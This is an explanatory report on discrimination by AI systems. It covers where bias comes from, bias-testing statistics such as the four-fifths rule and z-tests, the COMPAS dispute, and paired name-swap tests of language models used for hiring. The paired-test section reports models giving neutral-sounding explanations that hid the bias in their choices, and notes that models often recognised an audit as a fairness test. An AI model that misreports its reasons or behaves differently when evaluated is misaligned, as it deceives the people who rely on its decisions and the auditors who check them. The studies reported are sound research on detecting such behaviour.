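# Bias and discrimination in AI systems: self-governance, liability after harm, or mandatory testing

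## How AI systems come to discriminate, and three ways to respond

Algorithmic discrimination is the unequal treatment of groups by software or by people using it. Employers use such software to rank job applicants, banks to decide who gets a loan and at what rate, and public bodies to decide who qualifies for housing assistance or unemployment benefit. Much of this software uses machine learning. Engineers give a computer a large set of past cases, the training data, instead of writing the rules by hand, and the computer finds which features were correlated with the outcome of interest. The resulting set of correlations, the model, then scores new people. This process can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it.

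The developer of an AI system builds it, and the deployer uses it to make decisions. An employer that buys a tool for screening job applicants is a deployer. By the time the employer signs the contract, the developer has already made many of the choices that affect whether the tool discriminates.

Discrimination law protects only certain traits, called protected characteristics. For US employment, the *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), which the Department of Justice issued with other federal agencies, lists race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, age from 40 upwards, disability and genetic information. Disparate treatment, close to "direct discrimination" in European law, means treating someone worse because of such a characteristic, as when a firm rejects women because they are women. Disparate impact, close to the European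 "indirect discrimination", means that a neutral-looking practice harms one group more and lacks an adequate justification. For example, a minimum height for all staff will exclude more women than men, and whether it is unlawful depends largely on whether the job needs the height.

### Where the bias comes from

Most later accounts start from *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016), which sets out the ways data can produce discrimination that nobody planned. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, goes through them with cases.

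The most obvious way an AI system comes to discriminate is by learning from biased past decisions. In the 1980s, a British medical school with far more applicants than places wrote a program to sort them, using earlier years' admission files as examples. The program marked down women and people with an immigrant background because the earlier selectors had done the same. Amazon later dropped a system for screening job applicants after finding a similar bias. Its training data came mostly from men, and it penalised CVs with phrases such as "women's chess club", as *Invisible Filters* (2025) recounts.

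Data can also misrepresent some groups. Boston used a smartphone app that recorded bumps in the road as volunteers drove. Where fewer poor people own smartphones, potholes in poor districts go unrecorded, and the city had to look for ways to correct for this. Police records can instead overstate a district's share of crime. Officers who patrol one district heavily record more crime there, the figures then seem to justify more patrols, and the gap grows. In image recognition, Zuiderveen Borgesius reports error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, and suggests that training on photographs of mostly white men may explain some such failures.

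The choice of variables can also lead to discrimination. An employer that favours graduates of famous universities will disadvantage any group that rarely attends them. A bank's model may pick up that people in a certain postcode often default, and if the postcode correlates with racial origin, it works as a proxy, or stand-in, for it. A prejudiced firm could choose proxies on purpose, which would be harder to detect than open discrimination, but using the postcode harms the same people whether or not the firm intends it.

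The least visible route to discrimination is the choice of what to predict. No database directly measures whether someone is a "good employee", so somebody has to pick a measurable substitute. Suppose the company picks punctuality. People who live far from the office will score worse because of traffic and late trains. If immigrants tend to live further out, they will score worse as a group, however well they do the job.

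### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

The best-documented case of a badly chosen target comes from American hospitals. Large health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra appointments and attention from nurses. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to predict which patients will need the most care. By industry estimates, such software scores roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

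In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (*Science*, October 2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a widely used product at one large academic hospital. They had its inputs, scores and target, as well as the patients' health records, a combination outsiders rarely get. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put forward anyone scoring above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

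Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, so the score did not measure need equally well for both groups. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Their hypertension, diabetes and kidney disease were also more severe. To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

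The developer had left race out of the inputs. The problem arose because the software predicted next year's medical costs as a substitute for next year's medical need. It forecast costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, so a check against cost alone would have found little wrong with the model. But a Black patient cost on average $1,801 less a year than a White patient with the same number of chronic illnesses. To explain this gap, Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles such as transport and competing demands from work and child care, lower trust in the health system, and doctors' own behaviour. An accurate forecast of spending therefore understated how ill Black patients were.

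The researchers then trained three new models in the same way on the same patients, changing only the target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-scoring group when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it predicted flare-ups of chronic conditions. The patients flagged by the flare-up model accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for those flagged by the total-cost model. Lawyers call a model or practice a less discriminatory alternative if it serves the same purpose as another about as well, with a smaller gap between groups. Whether the flare-up model qualifies depends on how the purpose is defined, because these programmes exist both to treat the sick and to save money.

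After the researchers shared their results with the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients and found the same pattern. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new target that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. That figure comes from rescoring existing records. Obermeyer and colleagues describe a plan to build the improvement into a later version, but give no results on who received care afterwards.

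### Why deleting race or sex is not enough

In the hospital case there was no race variable to delete. Computer scientists call deleting protected characteristics "fairness through unawareness", and Ferrara (2026) explains in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that it fails because proxies for those characteristics remain in the data.

A CV can reveal ethnicity and gender even without a name. For *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 nameless CVs for real Singapore job advertisements, then made 4,000 variants that differed only in languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. They tested 18 large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, and found that the models could identify the intended ethnicity and gender almost perfectly. The models inferred ethnicity almost entirely from the languages listed. On a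 scale where 1 is perfect, one model's score fell from 0.97 with every clue present to 0.13 once the language line had been removed along with other clues. The models also ranked equally qualified candidates differently, most often placing Chinese men at the top and Malay and Indian women at the bottom. The study used deliberately stereotyped clues, so the size of these gaps shows how sensitive the models are and does not estimate discrimination in Singapore. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) finds that gender can also be inferred from the wording of German CVs written by language models, even after anonymisation and the removal of gendered language.

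Barocas and Selbst argue that deleting the proxies as well would make the predictions worse for everybody, because the same variables are often legitimately relevant to the decision.

Deleting personal details also makes discrimination harder to check for. Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, hides names, photographs, dates of birth and gender from its recruiters, and in 2021 it stopped asking new job seekers for their gender. For *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), Kaya and Bogers studied the portal's recommendation software. (Kaya works at Jobindex.) Only about two-fifths of the CVs stated a gender, so they inferred most of the rest from first names. They found that a woman in the database was about 70% as likely as a man to appear among the software's top candidates. They suspect the model learned habits from the years when recruiters still saw names and faces. But the comparison pool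 was every CV on the site, so some of the gap may reflect which jobs employers were advertising.

### What people do with the output

Most of these systems advise a person who then makes the decision, and that person can increase or reduce the bias. People tend to follow a computer's advice, a habit psychologists call automation bias. *BiasLab* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who saw recommendations from a racially biased AI chose the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time, while people without the AI chose evenly across groups.

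Professionals have done somewhat better, though not always by much. In the hospital study, 19.2% of the patients who finally entered the programme were Black. If the doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. If they had picked the patients with the worst predicted health at each score, it would have been 26.9%. The difference was larger for the Danish recruiters. On jobs where they looked at the software's list and then did their own search, a woman was 85% as likely as a man to be contacted, compared with 81% where they ignored the list. But the recruiters chose when to consult the list, so the two sets of jobs may differ in other ways.

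Human decisions made without software are also biased. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) summarises field experiments in which researchers send employers matching applications under different names. In one experiment with more than 83,000 applications, a distinctively Black name lowered the reply rate by 2.1 percentage points. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) stress in *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms* that human bias can also be harder to prove, because people's reasons are often ambiguous. A useful comparison of human and AI decisions therefore treats both as imperfect.

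Nor does software always lean the way people do. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a similar experiment on 14 language models. A model from 2023 favoured White names by 2.1 points; every later one showed either no significant gap or a tilt towards Black names. On gender, most of the later models favoured women for a first interview. Yet when Keita and colleagues asked five models to estimate a salary, all five gave the male version of the same CV more, by 1% to 3%. (Their male and female versions also differed in some descriptive wording, which explains part of that gap.)

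### Three remedies

Self-governance means that companies choose to test and correct their AI systems, under their own rules or voluntary standards. Reactive governance consists of complaints, lawsuits and enforcement that begin after suspected harm. Mandated testing is a legal duty to test for bias before or during use, even if no one has complained.

| Remedy | Who acts | When | On what information |
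|---|---|---|---|
| Self-governance | The developer or deployer, if it wishes | At any time, from design onwards | The firm's own data and full access to its own part of the system |
| Reactive governance | A person who suspects harm, or a public authority | After the suspected harm | At first only what outsiders can see; company records later, if a court or agency obtains them |
| Mandated testing | The developer or deployer, or an auditor it hires, because the law requires it | Before use, at intervals during use, or both | The data and measurements that the rule prescribes |

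Supervision resembles mandatory testing in that it needs no complaint to begin, but under supervision a regulator routinely examines firms itself. The remedies also affect one another. A company may test voluntarily because it fears a lawsuit, and a claimant may rely on figures from a mandatory test.

A hypothetical hiring tool shows when each of the three responses applies. A developer wants to rank applicants for call-centre jobs and trains a model to predict who will stay for two years, using one client's records of past employees. Women had left more often because the shifts clashed with school hours, so choosing this prediction target builds bias into the model. Only self-governance is likely to address the problem this early, because nobody outside the company knows that the tool exists. The developer may compare the scores of men and women and choose another target, or it may not check.

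Half a year later, an employer buys the tool. A law that requires testing before use applies at this stage. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, and the European Union's AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high-risk. An auditor might compare the shares of men and women the tool recommends and, following the US four-fifths rule, treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning. The employer can also voluntarily test the tool on its own applicants, whom the developer has never seen.

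The tool then ranks applicants for a year. Required tests may have to be repeated during that time, and a careful employer keeps monitoring the results. Reactive governance cannot begin until somebody suspects a problem, and a woman who is rejected knows only her own result, not those of the thousands of other applicants. A group of applicants might compare results, or an agency might notice a pattern, leading to a complaint and then a lawsuit in which the claimants can seek the companies' records. By then, the tool has ranked everyone who applied in the meantime.

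Gao and colleagues recount that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face class-action claims that its screening software discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. Workday developed the software, but the employers who used it made the hires.

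## How a bias test is carried out

A bias test measures how a system's outputs or errors differ between groups. The simplest version, common in hiring, needs only the number of people in each group who applied and the number the tool recommended. The result can depend heavily on what the tester decides to count.

### Choosing the decision, the groups and the data

A hiring tool may score each applicant, the employer may use the scores to draw up a shortlist, and a recruiter may interview some of the people on it. A tester could compare men and women at each of these stages and get different results. Keita and colleagues found that language models estimated higher salaries for men. When the models suggested jobs for the same CVs, the men's lists tilted only slightly towards management posts, so a test of the job lists alone would have found little bias.

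The tester also decides which groups to compare, such as men with women or Black women with White men. Narrow groups can reveal a disadvantage that broad ones hide, but they contain fewer people. If a tool selects half of the White men and only ten Black women have applied, changing one Black woman's result changes the ratio between the two groups' selection rates by 0.2. Ferrara found that standard measures often give false alarms for small groups and miss real gaps in large ones.

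The obvious data to use are the employer's records of its own past applicants. A new tool has no past applicants, so its developer may test it on other employers' applicants or on invented ones. US guidance calls for analyzing each job separately, since pooling jobs can hide a gap between groups. Applicants who never stated their sex or race are left out of the count. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, followed the guidance in leaving out any job with fewer than 30 applicants who stated their race.

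### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The tester uses the counts to calculate each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the tool selects or recommends. The tester then divides each group's rate by the highest rate of any group to get its impact ratio. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is 0.8.

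The four-fifths rule treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact. The tool in the example just passes, but it would fail with 39 women. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces US law against job discrimination, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb".

Bommasani and colleagues obtained the records of pymetrics, a company that scored job applicants on how they played online games. The records covered about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers. Among applicants who stated their race, the software recommended 58.3% of White, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is 0.90, well above the threshold, but the gaps were larger for some jobs.

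The ratio is very different if the tester counts rejections instead of selections. A tool that advances 98% of men and 95% of women has an impact ratio of 0.97, but it rejects women two and a half times as often as men. The four-fifths rule uses selections, so it rarely flags a tool that advances nearly everyone.

The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US agencies and employers have used for almost 50 years, but its official standing is now in doubt. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the disparate-impact provisions of Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination, are unconstitutional as the EEOC interprets them, and that the Guidelines rest on the same faulty reading. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC planned to repeal its part of the Guidelines through a final rule, projected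 for November 2026 and due to take effect in January 2027, but had not yet issued it. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advises employers to keep monitoring, because repealing the Guidelines does not end their liability for disparate impact.

### Testing whether the gap could be chance

Even a fair tool will rarely select exactly the same share of two groups, because applicants differ from round to round. A significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the measured one. Testers commonly use the pooled two-proportion z-test for selection rates.

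Suppose the tool selects a share s₁ of the n₁ applicants in the most-selected group and a share s₂ of the n₂ applicants in another. The tester first pools the two groups to get their joint selection rate, p̂, and then divides the gap by its standard error:

p̂ = (s₁n₁ + s₂n₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[ p̂ (1 − p̂) (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

The standard error, the denominator in the second formula, is the typical size of the gap that chance would produce if both groups had the same rate. By convention, a z of at least 1.96 counts as statistically significant, because chance would produce a gap that large in either direction only about one time in twenty. Bommasani and colleagues count a result as adverse impact only if the ratio is below 0.8 and z is at least 1.96.

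The four-fifths rule and a test of statistical significance can give different results. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 39 of 100 women. The ratio of the selection rates is 0.78, which fails the four-fifths rule. The pooled rate is 0.445 and the standard error is about 0.070, so z is 0.11 / 0.070, or about 1.6, below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. If the underlying rates were equal, chance would produce a gap at least this large roughly 12% of the time. This does not show that the tool is fair, because the sample is too small to tell. With 200 men and 200 women and the same selection rates, z would be 2.2, which is above the threshold.

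Now suppose a tool selects 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,700 of 10,000 women. The ratio is 0.94, which passes easily. But the standard error has shrunk to about 0.007, so z is about 4.2. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about twice in 100,000 tries, so the gap is almost certainly real. If the tool had selected women at the men's rate, 300 more women would have advanced.

Some tools only score applicants and leave the cut-off to the employer, so they have no selection rate of their own. For these tools, New York City's audit rules instead use the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. Suppose 400 men and 200 women apply, and 204 men and 96 women score above the median. The rates are 51% and 48%, the ratio is 0.94, and z is only 0.7. But if the employer interviews just the 60 highest scorers, and 48 of them are men and 12 are women, the rates are 12% and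 6%, and the same scores fail both tests.

| Case | Rate for men | Rate for women | Impact ratio | z | Four-fifths rule | Significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 men, 100 women | 50% | 39% | 0.78 | 1.6 | Fails | No |
| 10,000 men, 10,000 women | 50% | 47% | 0.94 | 4.2 | Passes | Yes |
| 400 men, 200 women: above the median | 51% | 48% | 0.94 | 0.7 | Passes | No |
| The same 600 people: top 60 scores | 12% | 6% | 0.50 | 2.3 | Fails | Yes |

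A tester who makes many comparisons will also find some significant gaps by chance. Twenty separate tests of a fair tool should produce about one such gap, so careful testers demand a larger z as the number of comparisons grows. For very small groups, Ferrara proposes using a different statistical method and stating the smallest gap the data could have revealed. Readers can then tell whether the test found no gap or included too few people to know.

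### When two kinds of equal accuracy conflict

An impact ratio takes no account of whether the tool's predictions are right. If the tester later learns what happened to people, it becomes possible to compare errors as well. Take a version of the call-centre tool that flags applicants who are likely to leave within two years, so that the employer can turn them down. Three rates describe how well it does:

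- The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of the people who really leave whom the tool flags.
- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of the people who really stay whom the tool flags by mistake.
- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of the flagged people who really leave.

Error-rate balance means that the true-positive and false-positive rates are the same for both groups. Equal predictive value, also called predictive parity, means that the positive predictive value (PPV) is the same for both. Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) shows that an imperfect tool cannot achieve both if the groups have different base rates, even though each sounds like a reasonable minimum. Base rates differ when the predicted outcome is more common in one group than in the other.

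The proof takes a few steps. In a group of N people with base rate p, Np people leave, and the tool correctly flags Np × TPR of them. The PPV fixes how many wrong flags go with each right one: (1 − PPV) / PPV. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing by the N(1 − p) people who stay gives the false-positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and true-positive rate (TPR) but different base rates p, then p/(1 − p) differs between them, so their false-positive rates must also differ.

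Suppose that 50% of women and 20% of men leave the call centre within two years, and that the tool has a positive predictive value and a true-positive rate of 0.8 for both. Among 1,000 women, 500 leave. The tool flags 400 of them, along with 100 of the 500 who would have stayed, so its false-positive rate is 20%. Among 1,000 men, 200 leave. The tool flags 160 of them, along with 40 of the 800 who would have stayed, so its false-positive rate is 5%. Among people who would have stayed, women are therefore four times as likely as men to lose the job by mistake, even though a flag is equally reliable for both sexes.

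The developer could cut the women's false-positive rate to 5%. If the tool still flagged 80% of the women who leave, its PPV for women would rise to 94%, so flagging a woman would require much stronger evidence than flagging a man. This would be hard to achieve, and the tool's predictive value would no longer be equal for women and men.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a related result for tools that give probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. They set three conditions:

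- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group with a score of 30%, 30% turn out to have the predicted outcome, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the positive class: people who do have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if the groups have equal base rates. It can come close to meeting all three only if one of those conditions nearly holds. The theorem applies however the scores are produced, whether by a better algorithm or by a panel of human judges who put numbers on risk.

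### The COMPAS dispute

Both papers grew out of an argument about COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate, on a scale of 1 to 10, how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and matched them with later criminal records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts a score of 5 or more as "higher risk" and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

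| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those not arrested again (FPR) | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those arrested again (1 − TPR) | 28% | 48% |
| Arrested again, among those rated higher risk (PPV) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the COMPAS tool was biased because, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to get a higher-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a higher-risk rating was about equally reliable for both races. Both findings are correct, because ProPublica compared false-positive rates while Northpointe compared predictive values.

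Chouldechova's formula relates a group's false-positive rate to its base rate, positive predictive value (PPV) and true-positive rate (TPR). For all defendants together, COMPAS had a PPV of 61% and a TPR of 63%. If it had achieved those figures for each race, the different base rates would still have produced false-positive rates of about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for White defendants. That difference accounts for about three-quarters of the gap that ProPublica measured. The rest comes from COMPAS's higher TPR for Black defendants.

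Critics also objected that ProPublica had set the bar for "higher risk" too low. But when ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more, Black defendants were still three times as likely as White defendants to get a false high-risk rating. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a mistake in how ProPublica assembled its records raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the mistake lowers the predictive values but barely changes the false-positive and false-negative rates on which ProPublica based its case.

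### Paired tests

A paired test keeps an application the same and changes only a signal of group membership, usually the name. This separates the effect of race or sex from that of related factors such as schooling or work history, which is hard to do with data on real people. The method comes from field experiments with matching job applications. It suits software even better, because a tester can give the same model the same CV thousands of times.

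Gao and colleagues used 6,006 real American advertisements for entry-level jobs and wrote four pairs of candidates for each, making 24,024 pairs. The two candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. The researchers told each of 14 language models to act as a hiring manager and to answer only "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview.

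The researchers used McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs in which the two candidates get different answers, because the other pairs contain no information about the direction of a bias. If b pairs favour the White name and c pairs favour the Black name, the test statistic is (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c), and a value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, split 953 to 443 in favour of White names, which gives a value of about 186. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, split 871 to 904, which gives about 0.6. The widest racial gap, 3.01 percentage points in favour of Black names, came from a small Llama model released in 2024.

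None of these racial gaps would fail the four-fifths rule. Even the Llama model's gap gives a ratio of about 0.93. The largest gender gap would fail. Claude 3 Haiku, an early 2024 model, favoured women by 5.8 percentage points and advanced only a quarter of all candidates, roughly 22% of men and 28% of women, for a ratio of 0.79. If it had advanced 80% of candidates with the same gap, the ratio would have been 0.93 and it would have passed.

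The paired design isolates the effect of the signal, but only under the instructions the tester uses. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first used short hiring prompts that told the models not to discriminate, and models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed almost no bias. The researchers then added details a real employer might include: the company's name and location, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Although the warnings against bias stayed in place, the models now consistently favoured Black and female candidates, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points. The models gave neutral-sounding reasons for their decisions, so reading their explanations would not have exposed the bias.

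*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) finds that the balance between assertive and caring words in a job posting also changes how models treat men and women.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) found much less bias in newer models. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, they sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The requests contained applications for jobs, loans and emergency treatment that differed only in the name. The models rated applications one at a time on a scale of 1 to 5, gave yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four candidates together. None of the 36 comparisons planned in advance was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The models rated job applications with Black names 0.047 points higher than those with White names, and the difference in yes-or-no decisions was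 0.2 percentage points.

Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial biases in the rankings to check that their method could detect bias. They measured a planted gap of 0.5 standard deviations as 0.48, but could not reliably detect gaps of 0.1 or less. They used short, bare prompts, and the models in Karvonen and Marks's study had also looked fair with prompts like these. Their result is good evidence that names alone have little effect on these five models when the instructions are simple, but it does not show what happens when an employer adds several paragraphs about its culture.

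The researchers also found that the candidate at the top of a list gained 0.11 of a place in the ranking, an effect about as large as any that race produced, or larger. Rewording the instructions had an effect of 0.01 points on Black candidates once the researchers compared applications of similar quality. It had first appeared to hurt them by 0.32 points because the Black names in that part of the test had landed on weaker applications. When candidates were identical except for their names, the models ranked them as equal every time. Asked afterwards what the request had been for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test in 89% of cases. They also ranked candidates as equal when they differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties may reflect the otherwise identical applications rather than recognition of a test. Either way, such a comparison gives little evidence of how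 a model ranks candidates who really differ, so the researchers had to vary the quality of the applications to learn anything from the rankings.

A tester must also decide how much of a person's identity to change. A CV may reveal sex through the name, title, pronouns and style of description. Keita and colleagues changed all of these together, then separated their effects on 300 CVs. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the salary gap, and descriptions such as "decisive" or "empathetic" accounted for the rest. Changing only the name would have produced a smaller gap, but when everything is changed, some people would regard part of the gap as a response to what the candidate wrote.

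### What the choice of metric decides

Paired tests and impact ratios reflect different ideas of discrimination. A paired test checks for disparate treatment, which means a worse result because of who somebody is. An impact ratio measures a difference in results whatever its cause, the starting point for a disparate-impact case. A minimum-height rule would pass any paired test, since changing the name on an application does not change the applicant's height, but it could fail the four-fifths rule by a wide margin.

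The choice of accuracy measure decides whose interests come first. Equal predictive value mainly serves the person who uses the score. If a flag is equally likely to be correct for both groups, a judge or employer has no statistical reason to treat flagged people differently by race or sex. Error-rate balance serves people who would have stayed in the job or committed no crime, because it gives them the same risk of a wrongful flag whichever group they belong to. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates suitable for employment or university admissions, but hard to justify for predicting crime. She also stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, which no statistic can define. Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend one condition over another.

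Which error rate a bias test should compare depends on what happens to the people a tool flags. A defendant with a high-risk score may go to jail, so a false positive harms the defendant. In the hospital programme that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, a high score brought extra care, so the harm fell on sick patients whom the software missed. Comparing false-positive rates there would have measured the less important mistake.

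Every accuracy measure also treats the recorded outcome as the truth. The COMPAS figures count new arrests, not new crimes, so if the police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, a tool can achieve equal predictive value by accurately predicting that difference. Similarly, the call centre's shifts clash with school hours, so a tool with equal predictive value will continue to reject more women until the employer changes the shifts. An employer that aims for equal selection rates will hire more women who are likely to leave, and must then either change the shifts or pay to replace them.

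## What a test result can and cannot establish

Suppose an auditor reports that the call-centre tool recommended 55% of the men and 40% of the women who applied, an impact ratio of 0.73. This ratio directly supports the claim that the tool selected these men and women at different rates. It does not directly support the claims that the tool caused the gap, that the gap is unjustified, or that other employers who use the tool will see the same gap.

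| Claim | Evidence it needs | What an impact ratio contributes |
|---|---|---|
| The tool selected the groups at different rates | Full counts for one job and one cut-off, with a significance test | It measures the gap |
| The tool caused the gap | Paired tests, or the same applicants run through another process | It gives a reason to look for a cause |
| The gap is unjustified | Evidence on whether scores predict job performance, and a search for less discriminatory alternatives | It gives a reason to ask for a justification |
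| The tool will behave the same in use | Results from the deployer's own applicants, at its own cut-off, repeated over time | It is a forecast that holds only if conditions stay the same |

A gap between men's and women's results can come from the applicants instead of the tool. For example, the employer may have advertised on a website where the men had more call-centre experience than the women. A paired test can show whether the tool reacts to a name or a pronoun, but not whether it gives too much weight to experience. To learn whether the tool made hiring more equal or less equal, a tester would have to put the same applicants through the employer's old process.

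Testers sometimes compare only men and women with similar qualifications, which helps separate the effect of sex from that of experience. But if they hold constant every variable the tool uses, they will find no gap, because applicants with the same entries get the same score. This is true even if one of those variables is a poor measure of ability that puts women at a disadvantage.

### How pooling hides gaps

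Suppose 100 people from group X and 100 from group Y apply for each of two jobs. For job A, the tool selects 80 people from group X and 50 from group Y. For job B, it selects 50 from group X and 80 from group Y. The impact ratio for each job is 50/80, or 0.625, which is below the four-fifths threshold. But across both jobs the tool selects 130 of 200 people from each group, so the pooled ratio is 1.0.

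Pooling results across jobs can also create a gap between groups that exists in neither job. Suppose the tool selects 80% of applicants for job A and 20% of applicants for job B, whatever their group. If 80 of 100 people in group X apply for job A and the other 20 for job B, while group Y does the reverse, the pooled selection rates are 68% for X and 32% for Y, a ratio of 0.47.

Bommasani and colleagues analyzed pymetrics records for 1,746 positions from December 2018 to December 2022. With all positions pooled, no group's impact ratio fell below 0.8. But when they tested positions one at a time, they found adverse impact on Black applicants in 136 of the 772 positions they could test for that group (17.6%). They then allowed for the number of tests with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false alarms to at most 5% of the positions flagged. This left 82 positions (10.6%).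 The corrected figure was 5.3% for Asian applicants and 0.5% for White applicants.

The 82 positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. If the models had recommended Black applicants for these jobs as often as the most-selected group, 11,513 more of their applications would have advanced. Pooling by occupation was enough to hide most of the gaps. In computing and mathematical jobs, for example, the combined impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the threshold, yet 15 of 48 positions showed adverse impact before the correction.

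These gaps appeared even though pymetrics tries to remove bias from every model before a client uses it. An earlier study funded by the company had found that the seven models it examined included a constraint for this purpose. The reason for the gaps is unclear because Bommasani and colleagues could not see how pymetrics developed its models. One possibility is that applicants for a particular job differed from the people on whom pymetrics had checked the model.

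These results are easy to overstate. In Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary for general readers, the researchers write that the tools "increase racial bias". Their study did not measure an increase, because they had no record of how the employers treated applicants before buying the software. The summary also says the AI "discriminated" in positions with adverse impact, although the paper notes that adverse impact does not necessarily make an employer's conduct illegal.

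### When the same people are rejected everywhere

An impact ratio compares groups at one employer, so it cannot show whether several employers are rejecting the same person. Bommasani and colleagues could check for this because pymetrics gave each applicant a single identifier. Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% received no recommendation at all. On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applicants for a position. If four independent decisions had each rejected applicants at that rate, only about 3% of people would have been rejected all four times. The researchers also used the actual rejection rates of the positions people applied for, and still found more repeated rejection than independent decisions would produce.

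Of the 522 people who applied for ten positions, 4% (about 20 people) received no recommendation, but about 3,600 people applied for four positions and failed all four.

Forty-two models served more than one company, and an applicant gets the same score each time from the same model. More often, employers had different models that used the same game results, which pymetrics kept for 330 days. The researchers compared the pymetrics results with the field experiment that sent more than 80,000 invented applications to large US companies, where repeated rejections were about as common as they would be if each company had decided independently.

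The researchers also asked pymetrics to run a random sample of applicants through its other models, and obtained results for 939 people and 495 models. Every applicant would have received a recommendation from at least 52 models. But people apply for only some jobs, which they choose by location and occupation. In a simulation that allowed for this, people had to apply to 25 models before their chance of rejection by all of them fell below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent.

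### Validity and fairness

Bommasani and colleagues could not tell whether the people the models repeatedly rejected would have done the jobs well. They had no measure of validity, meaning how well a score predicts what the employer wants to know, usually job performance.

To measure a tool's validity, an employer can use it to score people, record their later performance, such as sales or supervisors' ratings, and calculate how closely the two agree. But the employer can record performance only for the people it hired, so it never learns whether the tool was wrong about the others. Supervisors may also rate some groups unfairly, and a tool that predicts their ratings well will then look valid while reproducing the bias.

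A tool can be fair by one measure without being valid, or the reverse. An employer that picked applicants by lottery would have an impact ratio close to 1.0 over time, but the lottery would not show who could do the job. A strength test for firefighters may predict performance well and still select far fewer women than men. The hospital software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied predicted costs accurately, which made it valid for forecasting spending but poor at identifying who was ill.

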